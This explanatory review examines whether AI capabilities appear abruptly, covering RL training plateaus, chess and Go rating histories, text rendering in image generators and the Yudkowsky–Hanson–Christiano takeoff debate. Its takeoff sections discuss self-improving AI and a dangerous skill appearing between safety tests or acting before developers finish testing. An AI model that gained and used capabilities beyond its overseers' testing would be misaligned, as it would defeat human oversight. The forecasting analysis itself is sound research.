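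Both the competition and the self-collected data are necessary for the problem, which largely disappeared when each skill had its own parameters or when the agent learned from uniformly random actions instead of its own choices. Even a few random actions can help. If the agent in the one-parameter model has two possible actions and picks at random 10% of the time, the wait from 0.1% to 10% falls from 1,000 units to about 74. This works because a random choice between two actions is right half the time, but a random sequence of hundreds of actions almost never is.

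Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, tested for interference within single video games. When an agent stalled at 6,600 points in Montezuma's Revenge, they started a second agent from that point and trained it separately. It reached as many as 14,500 points. Across the Atari games, a second agent improved the score in 75% of cases, with a median gain of 25%. Training the original agent for twice as long gave a median gain of only 3.3%, and doubling the network's size gave 7.4%.

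The second agent also had an easier start, since it practised only the part of the game beyond the stall. Fedus and colleagues reply that the first agent's stored experience already included that part, but it may have practised there less. Their measurements of prediction error are better evidence. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on one part of the game worsened predictions in all the other parts they examined. In Pong, where a second agent brought no significant gain, training on one part usually improved predictions in the others. These agents learned to predict future reward rather than adjusting a policy directly, so the results support the general idea more than the exact equation.

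### Short tasks that bring longer ones within reach

Learning one skill can also help a network learn another. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* that a network trained on a mixture of short and long tasks can progress from one to the next without anyone scheduling the order. Each task gives a starting state and a list of operations to apply in turn, and the network gets a reward only if the final state is right.

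The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The network can already perform any single operation almost perfectly. Training changes only its attention, which selects the operation to apply at each step, and attention starts out evenly spread.
- The operations form a particular kind of mathematical group in which order matters, and the number of possible states, *d*, is very large.
- Applying the wrong operations almost never leads to the right final state by accident.
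- Task lengths increase by a fixed ratio, every length is equally common, and training follows the exact average gradient.

If Δ is roughly the network's reliability at each step, its success rate on a task of *L* steps is about Δ^*L*. The learning signal from that task is proportional to Δ^*L*(1 − Δ). At 90% reliability, the network solves 59% of 5-step tasks but only 2.5% of 35-step tasks. At 99%, it solves 95% of the 5-step tasks and 70% of the 35-step tasks. The real gap between short and long tasks is wider, because a longer task spreads attention over more operations, which makes each step less reliable.

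When the next task length is only moderately longer, the network starts getting a useful signal from it while still learning from the shorter one. If the next length is much longer, the network learns almost all it can from the shorter task before the longer one becomes feasible. Between those two points, it still improves, but very slowly and without any visible reward.

Huang and colleagues define the plateau as the time between 99% success at one task length and 1% at the next. For large ratios, the plateau's duration grows in proportion to *d* raised to a fixed power, apart from factors that also apply to the rise. The rise from 1% to 99% is much shorter, and its duration is at most proportional to the length of the new task. For moderate ratios, the plateau is shorter by a factor of a power of *d*, but the bound on the rise is the same. As with the one-parameter model, we can learn much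 more from the theory about changes in the plateau than about changes in the rise.

The researchers tested the theory by training a small network on two mixtures of shorter and longer tasks. When the tasks took 5, 15 and 45 steps, the network learned the shorter ones first and then the longer ones, but when they took 5 and 35 steps, success on the longer task stayed near zero for the whole run. The second result confirms the predicted plateau but not the jump after it. The test also used operations whose order doesn't matter, contrary to the theorem's assumptions, although the researchers expect this to have little effect at these task lengths.

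They also trained language models to multiply numbers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it trained only on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but its accuracy stayed at zero for 1,000 updates on five-digit numbers. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to multiply five- and six-digit numbers. When the training data mixed problems with small gaps in length, harder problems became solvable one after another. With large gaps, accuracy on some lengths improved only after a long delay, and accuracy on the hardest problems stayed at zero.

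### Denser rewards, exploration and mixed difficulty

If rare success causes the wait, rewarding partial progress should shorten it. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on puzzles that require writing programs in an invented language. A language model with 4 billion parameters failed in all 128 attempts per puzzle, and training with a pass-or-fail reward did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with the rate of complete solutions still below 1%.

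When Sun and colleagues switched back to the pass-or-fail reward at that point, success stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. Partial credit made learning possible but not gradual, which is what the theory would predict if partial credit only raised the starting probability. On a harder set of puzzles, even partial credit produced no complete solutions. Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but it differs from the standard case because the model was also failing on its training puzzles before the jump.

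Better exploration should also help if it makes success more likely, but more varied behaviour does not always do that. Qu and colleagues rewarded a language model for keeping its word choices varied while it trained on hard mathematics problems. It solved no more of them than with ordinary training, and its output became increasingly random. When they instead showed the model the beginning of a human solution, it later solved more of the problems without this help. Starting hide-and-seek games from useful positions halved the experience needed, probably for the same reason.

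Results conflict on whether adding easier problems to training helps a model learn harder ones. In the multiplication experiments, easier problems made harder ones learnable. But when Qu and colleagues mixed 256 easier mathematics problems with 256 hard ones, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first, then levelled off below what it achieved when trained on the hard problems alone. In a test with just two problems, adding an unrelated easy one greatly slowed learning of the hard one. Their account is inconsistent about whether a closely related easy problem helped slightly or also slowed learning. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also finds that learning to solve some problems can make a language model less likely to solve others.

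The likely explanation is that Huang and colleagues' tasks all use one skill at different lengths, so progress on one can hardly harm another. Sun and colleagues' results support this. Their model mastered the target puzzles, which involved finding patterns, after practice on pattern-matching puzzles but not after practice on number puzzles of similar difficulty. Mixing easier and harder tasks should therefore shorten the stall when the easier tasks teach part of the harder one, and may lengthen it when the tasks compete.

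### When the opponent determines the reward

In self-play, the value of a skill can change during training. If using the skill raises the agent's average reward by *g*, the growth law becomes

d*p*/d*t* = *g* *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

and the wait is roughly 1/(*g* × *p*). In hide-and-seek, moving a ramp to a wall gains the seekers little until the hiders build shelters. When shelters appear, *g* rises and the seekers begin to learn from their occasional successes.

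If moving ramps wastes time before the first shelters appear, *g* is negative and the seekers gradually stop doing it. If *p* fell from 1% to 0.1% during that period, the wait after the shelters appear would be about ten times as long.

Under this model, one side's behaviour is not enough to forecast when a new strategy will appear, because the wait also depends on how often the opponent creates situations where the strategy earns reward. Researchers could test this by playing seekers saved before the ramp phase against hiders that already build shelters and counting how often the seekers get in. If the theory is right, seekers that get in more often at the start should learn to use ramps sooner, but once they begin to improve, their success rate should rise about as fast as that of other seekers.

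## Records of successive systems in chess, Go and image generation

The studies described so far follow a single training run or compare models that researchers trained side by side. People outside the laboratories mostly see finished systems, released months or years apart, and the debate about takeoff is largely about how much each system improves on the last. Chess programs have a rating history of more than 60 years, and Go programs have a shorter one with a sharp break from trend in 2015. No single measure of how well image generators render text covers the whole period.

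### Chess since 1957

Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 was the first to play a complete game of chess. Its rating was probably about 800, the level of a human beginner, though the evidence is poor. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman play to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. No human has had a rating above 2,882. By that reckoning, machines took 49 years to go from beginner level to superhuman play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one short match doesn't establish a higher rating.

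The Swedish list begins in 1984 with a program rated 1,631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. That rating is slightly above an average player's, so programs took about 22 years to go from amateur to champion strength. They have kept improving since, and Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules of the game*, puts the current version of Stockfish at around 3,653.

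*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess programs' ratings on the Swedish list rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by 50 points a year. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found a rise of 37.6 points a year over a longer record, from 1957 to 2019. At either rate, a program one year's progress ahead of another scores only 55% to 57% against it.

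### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts compares each new record with what the earlier trend would have produced by that date. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new record of 800 units represents 100 years of progress at that rate. Since five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of more than ten years substantial and one of more than 100 years large.

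Subtracting the elapsed time means that a long stall followed by a catch-up doesn't count as a jump. The result also depends on which stretch of history the researchers judge should set the trend. When progress speeds up, they generally start a new trend at the third point, so after a run of fast advances, later ones are soon measured against the faster rate.

The method finds no jump of ten years or more in the Swedish ratings between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports only a four-year jump in 2008. The group elsewhere dates a jump of just over five years to 2007. This is probably the same event, since five years of progress in one year makes a four-year discontinuity. Ten years is a high threshold in chess because, at 50 points a year, it means a gain of at least 500 points, enough to score about 95% against the previous best program.

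Even the small jump in 2008 had two causes. The Swedish testers doubled the speed of their processors, quadrupled the number of cores and moved to a 64-bit operating system, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. At the same time, a new version of Rybka took the lead. Grace found that this version also produced large jumps on two other rating lists, whose testers had not changed their hardware.

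AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, including chess, and reports that 20 of them contained a substantial discontinuity. Ten events were clear jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The group had verified only about five such cases when it called these jumps rare. However, the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat the figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

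The list includes AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to deep learning. Its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend, although that trend was based on only two years of contest results. Go is not among the finished cases, but the group describes recent Go programs as a "particularly important" case to check, adjusting for hardware, in a list of research projects quoted in *Discontinuous Progress*.

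### Go before and after AlphaGo

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range, from being better than beginners by 1987 to being better than the best humans by 2017. They crossed most of the top of that range in the final two years of that period.

Before then, people often measured progress in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player puts on the board at the start. In a contest against strong young players that ran until 2000, programs improved by a little under one stone a year on average, but irregularly. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change during one three-year period.

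Progress seems to have slowed by the early 2010s. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* reports that the program Zen reached the amateur rank of 5 dan on an online server in 2011. Zen beat a top professional with a four-stone handicap in 2012, and another program, Crazy Stone, did the same in 2013. In 2014 Crazy Stone lost an even match against a 6-dan amateur, though it won one game. When DeepMind tested the two programs in 2015, the best rank either had reached was 6 dan.

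That October, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) rated Crazy Stone at 1,929 and AlphaGo at 2,890 when AlphaGo ran on one machine, or 3,140 when it ran on many. Three stronger versions followed within two years, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives their ratings.

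| Program | Date | Rating | Gain | Main hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | | 32 ordinary processors |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 176 graphics processors (GPUs) |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 48 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 4 TPUs |

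The first two AlphaGo versions are named after the opponents they beat. The third, Master, is named after the name it used online, where it won all 60 of its games against top professionals. The gain in playing strength from AlphaGo Lee to Master was almost as large as the gain from Crazy Stone to the first AlphaGo, so the record after 2015 has at least two big steps.

### Was AlphaGo a ten-year jump?

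Under AI Impacts' method, the number of years of progress that the first AlphaGo's lead represents depends on the earlier trend in Go programs. One amateur rank is worth about 230 rating points and roughly one handicap stone. If programs had been gaining a stone a year, as in the 1990s, AlphaGo's lead of 1,215 points represented about five years of progress. If they had gained only one rank between 2011 and 2015, or 58 points a year, the lead represented about 21 years.

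The slower trend is uncertain because ranks are whole numbers. A program that moves from 5 dan to 6 dan may have improved only slightly or by nearly two ranks. If programs improved by two ranks in four years, AlphaGo's lead comes to about 11 years, barely over the threshold.

Expert forecasts fit the slower trend better. Silver, Huang and colleagues write that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. Fan Hui's rating was 2,908, or 979 points above Crazy Stone's, so a ten-year wait implies growth of about 98 points a year. Growth of a stone a year would have implied a win in about four years. The surprise therefore shows that progress departed from experts' expectations, which were themselves judgements about a noisy record.

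The ratings are less precise than they look. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and losing one more would have cut the rating gap implied by that score by about 120 points. The researchers got better information by giving opponents four handicap stones. With that handicap, AlphaGo still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone.

Release dates also affect how abrupt progress looks. If DeepMind had kept its work private until AlphaGo Zero, the public record would show a single step of 3,256 points, equal to 14 years of progress at the faster of the two earlier rates and 57 years at the slower one. With the intermediate versions included, the same two years of research look like a new and much steeper trend.

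### Hardware, method and money

AlphaGo's developers also tested it with parts removed and on smaller machines, which makes a rough adjustment for hardware possible.

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|
| Search without any of the deep neural networks, 8 GPUs | 1,457 | −472 |
| Complete, 1 GPU | 2,181 | 252 |
| Complete, 2 GPUs | 2,738 | 809 |
| Complete, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 961 |
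| Complete, 176 GPUs on many machines | 3,140 | 1,211 |

Adding the neural networks that guide its search raised AlphaGo's rating by more than 1,400 points on the same machine. Without the networks, it was weaker than the programs it replaced.

The networks needed suitable hardware, though. With one GPU, AlphaGo's lead was about one amateur rank, or less than five years of progress even on the slower trend. With two GPUs, the lead equalled 14 years of progress on that trend. The steep rise suggests that a single GPU was too slow for a search designed for several. The ratings for one and two GPUs also come from games with two seconds per move, while the other programs had five. It isn't obvious which version is the fair comparison with Crazy Stone, which used no GPUs.

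Closing a gap of 961 points with more computing power alone would take roughly 750 to 8,000 times as much, based on two estimates. Grace found that making a Go program six times faster added about 260 points in the middle of the range and less at higher levels. Thompson and colleagues estimated a gain of 246 points from a tenfold increase in computing power.

The later versions gained strength while using less hardware. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) shows the chips' rated power consumption falling by about three-quarters from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee, and much further in later versions. To find out where the strength came from, the AlphaGo Zero team trained four networks on the same games. A newer type of network, with shortcuts between layers, added over 600 points. Using one network both to choose moves and to judge positions added about 600 more. Together, these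 gains nearly equal the difference between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, so the later progress came from several improvements rather than one insight.

These comparisons include only the hardware used during play, not during training. Training the network that evaluated positions in the first AlphaGo took 50 GPUs for a week, and AlphaGo Zero's final training run lasted 40 days. Funding and staffing for Go programs also changed abruptly. Grace's 2013 survey found that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs, whereas the first AlphaGo paper has 20 authors, nearly all from a company owned by Google. Some of the jump in Go performance may therefore reflect a sudden rise in investment in a problem that had received little.

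Chess developers had been increasing their computing power for decades, which may be why their record is smoother. In Thompson and colleagues' data, the computing power used by chess programs grew by 38% a year, and each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 points. Together, these figures imply a gain of about 34 points a year, or nine-tenths of all progress.

That share is probably too high. Software improved over the same decades, so a comparison across years attributes some of the gains from better software to computing power. The Swedish testers' upgrade in 2008 is a more direct check. It offered up to eight times the raw computing power, which should have added about 220 points, but the average program gained 120. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study that found a modern program would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. According to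 a summary of Grace's findings on AI Impacts' wiki, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware across the areas studied.

### AlphaZero's four hours

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. It also learned shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. This table uses the training times and 100-game matches reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The leads are calculated from the match scores.

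| Game | Training time to overtake an earlier program | Opponent in the final match | AlphaZero's score | Lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Stockfish | 64% | 100 |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | Elmo | 91% | 402 |
| Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days of training | 60% | 70 |

*Truth from Zero* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 games of chess and drew 72, which implies a lead of about 100 rating points, or about two years of progress at the rate of the Swedish list. In a longer match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost six, which implies a lead of about 50 points. These figures may understate the difference in skill, because frequent draws between strong players compress chess ratings. But even a lead several times as large would be below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

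The four-hour figure for AlphaZero comes from one training run and depends heavily on how many machines DeepMind used. AlphaZero generated its practice games on 5,000 TPUs at once. On a single chip, the same games would have taken more than two years. The run also passed through every level of human skill, from beginner to champion, but nobody outside DeepMind faced those versions. For everyone else, the best available chess program was already very strong and became slightly stronger.

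A long training run can also produce a large improvement over earlier systems. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Lee for several months, and it was about 600 rating points stronger than any program before it. AlphaGo Zero later surpassed it after 36 hours of training. Its developers report that learning, as measured by rating, "progressed smoothly". However, AlphaGo Zero learned to read ladders only much later in training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early. Neither the length of a training run nor the smoothness of its rating curve determines how much the next published system will improve on earlier ones.

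AlphaZero may have been a larger advance in generality, since the same method worked in three games. AI Impacts had heard this argument but had not investigated it, and questioned whether anyone had put much effort into generality before. Without earlier attempts, there would be no trend to compare AlphaZero with.

### Text in images since 2022

Generated text also lacks a test that covers every system from 2022 to 2026, so nobody can express its improvement in years of earlier progress. The only records are developers' descriptions and, for the later systems, scores.

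In 2022 OpenAI acknowledged that its image generator DALL·E 2 struggled to produce coherent text, and the documentation for Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, stated that it could not render legible text. Google's Parti wrote short signs correctly in selected images that same year, but Google did not release the model, so dating the skill by what the public could use would place it too late.

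OpenAI's DALL·E 3 could write short phrases in 2023. Its developers had trained it on detailed machine-written captions that included prominent words in the pictures. They called the skill unreliable and suspected that the character-blind text encoder was part of the cause. In 2024 the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 added a large T5 text encoder to two smaller ones. When they removed it in a test, spelling worsened much more than the images' appearance did. FLUX.1-dev, also from 2024, got about half of the short phrases right in the encoder study described earlier.

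Image generators then began to render longer passages of text. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, a general model that also handled text, and it could produce menus and diagrams with many labels. Qwen-Image followed in August. It was trained first on images without text, then on simple words, and then on whole paragraphs, and it scored nearly perfectly on the test of long English text discussed earlier. In November Google advertised its Nano Banana Pro model for short slogans and long paragraphs in several languages. In 2026 HiDream-O1-Image scored slightly higher than Qwen-Image on the long-text test.

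Accuracy in other scripts lagged behind English. Qwen-Image could write long English passages but still got most of the rarer Chinese characters wrong. LongCat-Image's developers later reported wider coverage. The record is therefore better described as several steps, from short phrases to paragraphs and from common characters to rare ones. Most steps came with a change in captions, encoders or practice data, often several at once.

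Comparing the wrong systems can make these steps look like one leap. Janus-Pro, released in January 2025, failed the long-text test almost completely, while Qwen-Image scored nearly perfectly seven months later. But Janus-Pro was never the best system at rendering text. Its images were small, with little room for a paragraph, and FLUX.1-dev had been rendering short phrases since the previous summer. A record of progress over time has to compare each new system with the best earlier one, as the chess lists do.

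The long-text test dates from 2025, when leading generators could already write sentences. Developers rarely build a test that every system fails, so the recorded scores tend to start when systems have nearly acquired a skill, and then rise fast. A test of single letters in 2022 could have recorded earlier progress, but it would have been little help in predicting when generators could write paragraphs. The best generators are now so close to a perfect score that the long-text test can't register even a large advance.

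## What these cases imply for arguments about takeoff

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one AI system could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. In 2017, soon after the Go program AlphaGo Zero appeared, they wrote essays disagreeing about what it meant for that question. The essays predate the studies of hide-and-seek, AlphaZero's chess concepts and Parti's lettering, but drawing conclusions about takeoff from those cases requires many of the same inferences.

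### What Yudkowsky and Hanson took from AlphaGo Zero

Hanson expected progress in AI to depend on a great deal of knowledge about each field and on specialised parts from many companies, so no single laboratory would get far ahead. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, replies that AlphaGo Zero discarded everything humans had learned about Go and played better than its predecessors. It was also simpler than they were, and it came from one laboratory. ("Foom" is slang for a runaway gain in ability.)

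Yudkowsky also stresses that in two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. He had expected gains that fast to come mainly from AI systems improving themselves, which AlphaGo did not do, and he admits he would have lost money betting against such gains. He slightly overstates the jump, because programs had already beaten professionals who gave them a handicap, and AlphaGo's initial lead may have equaled as little as five years of earlier progress.

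Hanson replied that the debate was about whether one system could outdo the whole world at tasks as varied as those in the world economy. Computers have long had simple, general tools that beat humans at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he counted AlphaGo Zero as one more. Most software combines such tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that single innovations rarely bring big leaps and that most gains come from many small innovations.

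Their disagreement is therefore partly about how many tools are still missing. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a program can do without human knowledge when it can play millions of games against itself, but much weaker evidence about how close anyone was to a general system. It would have played Go equally well whether such a system needed one more idea or a thousand. Hanson grants that neither view is easy to prove wrong. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he names evidence that could change his mind, including single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance and important design differences between human brains and those of other primates.

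### Christiano's argument from usefulness

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, later became the leading defender of gradual progress, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, because it is easier to build, and that this version will already transform the world. He predicts world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so.

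One objection comes from evolution. Humans can build nuclear power stations and chimpanzees can't, although their brains are similar and the two species separated recently by evolutionary standards. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for that kind of ability, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful. He argues that features nobody is trying to improve often change quickly, but usefulness should improve more steadily.

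In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it added little to existing AI techniques. Christiano's argument allows for a jump in a field that had received little investment until a rich company arrived. That is a fair defence for Go, but it would not work for a jump in general capability today, because the largest AI companies are already spending heavily on it.

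Yudkowsky also brought up EfficientZero, an agent that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He thought it might refute Christiano's view as applied to the most general agents of the time. But he had trouble finding out how many frames its predecessor, MuZero, would have needed, so he didn't know whether the improvement was threefold or tenfold.

Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that a technology can be nearly complete and have almost none of its eventual effect. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons is a fixed multiple of the one before. After 5,000 generations, a multiple of 0.999 leaves fewer than 1% of the starting number of neutrons, while a multiple of 1.001 produces about 148 times the starting number. He expects AI that improves itself to have a similar threshold.

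The reactor example also shows that a sudden effect can come with warning. Power output changes little until the reaction takes off, but someone who measures the multiple can watch it approach 1. Researchers would need a comparable measure to get such a warning for AI, and the game studies suggest that they often won't know what to measure until after the capability has appeared.

### From training runs to released systems

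Katja Grace of AI Impacts has written that by "discontinuity" she usually means one system doing much better than the previous one. She doesn't see why a jump during training would matter unless it made the new system much better than its predecessor. By that standard, AlphaZero's rapid progress through every level of human chess during training was not a discontinuity, because the finished program was only modestly stronger than Stockfish.

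A jump during training can still become a jump between products if developers end one run before it and the next run after it. Suppose a company had released versions of the hide-and-seek agents after 30, 90, 270 and 810 million episodes of training. By the timings in the original experiment, the first two versions would build shelters, the third would add ramp use and ramp defence, and the fourth would add box surfing. Customers would see no new strategy in the second release and two in the third, although training had tripled each time. More frequent releases would separate the two ramp strategies but would not make either appear more gradually.

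Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not base the case for fast takeoff on jumps during training either. He has said that nobody claims AlphaZero's learning curve had massive discontinuities. He thinks the important point is that DeepMind took apart the earlier design and rebuilt it into one that learned much faster. He expects some future systems to surpass all human knowledge within an afternoon, shortly after they first start working.

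That argument depends on how long a whole run takes compared with the time people need to test the system and respond. AlphaGo Zero illustrates it better than hide-and-seek does, because it surpassed AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours while its rating rose smoothly. Abrupt gains within a run would matter more if the system could affect the outside world before its developers finished testing it. None of the game agents could do that, so their abrupt gains put nobody at risk.

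### From one skill to general capability

Even if single skills jump from one release to the next, overall capability may not. Suppose that it is the share of 100 equally important skills that the best system has, and that each skill switches on at a random time during some period, independently of the others. After a fraction *t* of the period, the expected share is *t*, and its standard deviation is

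√(*t*(1 − *t*)/100).

At the midpoint, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so the system will usually have between 40% and 60% of the skills. In any twentieth of the period, it will gain about five skills, give or take two. The total therefore rises in nearly a straight line, much as the loss falls smoothly in Zhao's model of separate skills.

The result changes if skills arrive in groups.

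| How the 100 skills arrive | Standard deviation at the midpoint | Shape of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5 points | Nearly a straight line |
| In 10 groups of 10 | 16 points | Steps of 10 points |
| In 5 groups of 20 | 22 points | Steps of 20 points |
| All together | 50 points | A single jump |

Skills can also share a prerequisite. If all 100 need a component that arrives halfway through the period, the total stays at zero until then, jumps to about 50% and climbs steadily afterwards. This is close to Yudkowsky's view of human evolution, in which abilities that developed for making stone tools and outwitting rivals were also enough for building spaceships. Hanson's picture of many small innovations is closer to the case where skills are independent.

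Even if the 100 skills arrive independently, the total rises abruptly if they all arrive within the same tenth of the period. A large increase in investment could cause this without any common component.

AlphaZero's chess concepts seem more like a group of abilities that appear together, although they overlap so much that they may amount to only a few separate skills. Hanson could accept that related abilities within one game can improve together. It would be stronger evidence against his view if chess, translation and programming all improved suddenly in the same system.

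The hide-and-seek phases came at separate times, but they were also not independent, because most strategies were responses to earlier ones. If each of the six phases counted equally, a total score out of 100 would rise in steps of about 17 points. Six skills are too few for averaging to hide the jumps, and long pauses are more likely when skills depend on earlier ones. Neither case is therefore evidence that total capability rises smoothly, and neither involves enough unrelated skills to be evidence against a smooth rise in a broader system.

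Skills also differ in importance. If the ability to do AI research made up 30% of a system's usefulness, its arrival would raise the total by 30 percentage points, even if the other skills arrived smoothly. It could also make the other skills arrive sooner, unlike learning a chess concept or how to spell the words on a sign.

### From games to open-ended work

Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and an unlimited supply of practice games. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it is a closed system, but replies that humans had the same rules and still needed centuries to reach a level that AlphaGo Zero surpassed in three days. He argues that people who rely on the rest of the world being much harder to learn quickly should state this as an assumption and look for evidence against it.

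Some of that evidence now comes from mathematics. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how models went from being unable to reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. This rise took about three years, but it can't be plotted as a single curve because each stage used a different, harder test. Unlike Go, mathematics has no opponent, and these models are much more general than AlphaGo Zero.

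In mathematics, as in Go, a computer can often check the result. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI research depends less on such questions, because laboratories mainly want to know whether a new method makes training more efficient or models smarter, and they can find out by trying it. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as next year.

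Rapid progress in mathematics weakens the objection that such progress happens only in games. It also suggests that reliable checking matters more than fixed rules of play. AI research has reliable checking only in part, because a large training run takes much longer and costs much more than a game of Go, so a laboratory can't test millions of runs as AlphaZero tested moves. Small experiments are cheaper, but a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

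Even near-complete mastery of games need not imply an imminent takeoff. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam by next year. But Erdil gives only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

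### From famous cases to typical ones

Christiano asked people who expect a fast takeoff for the historical examples that best fit their view. Yudkowsky's answers included fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aircraft, AlphaGo, and DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, AlphaFold 2. These are famous partly because they were so much better than what came before, which makes them a poor sample for estimating how often jumps occur.

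Selective reporting can make abrupt capabilities look much more common than they are. Suppose that 2% of skills appear abruptly and that researchers are 20 times as likely to write about an abrupt skill as about any other. About 29% of the skills they write about will then be abrupt. Hide-and-seek and Parti's signs became well known through this kind of selection, while few people remember an agent whose steering improved slightly every day.

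Studies that do not start from a known jump are more informative about how often jumps occur. Jones found no jumps in Hex, while Park and colleagues found one in CLIP's ability to read text but not in its object recognition. There are too few of these studies to estimate a rate, and they may be biased toward smooth curves. Researchers who want a scaling law have reason to choose measures and ranges where a smooth curve fits, as when Hilton and colleagues left out the earliest part of training.

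How much this selection matters depends on the question. A few genuine jumps are enough to show that a dangerous skill could appear between two safety tests. To decide how often to test, a developer needs to know how common such jumps are and how much training they take. Famous examples can help a developer estimate how much training a jump takes, but not how common jumps are.

### Broad measures of progress in 2026

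The most direct evidence about overall progress comes from recent general models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of the evaluation organisation METR found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. They fitted two straight lines that meet at the change, so the loss began to fall faster but did not suddenly drop. Nine months at the new rate equal about 5.3 years at the old one, which would put OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend. That is a large gain, but well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

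The bend may come from OpenAI's own history. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, OpenAI's releases improved more abruptly than the underlying research did, as DeepMind's would have if it had kept AlphaGo private until AlphaGo Zero.

Loss is also only a partial measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out the reinforcement learning stage, the part of a language model's training most like AlphaZero's. Two broader capability measures, ECI and MCI, do not show the break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

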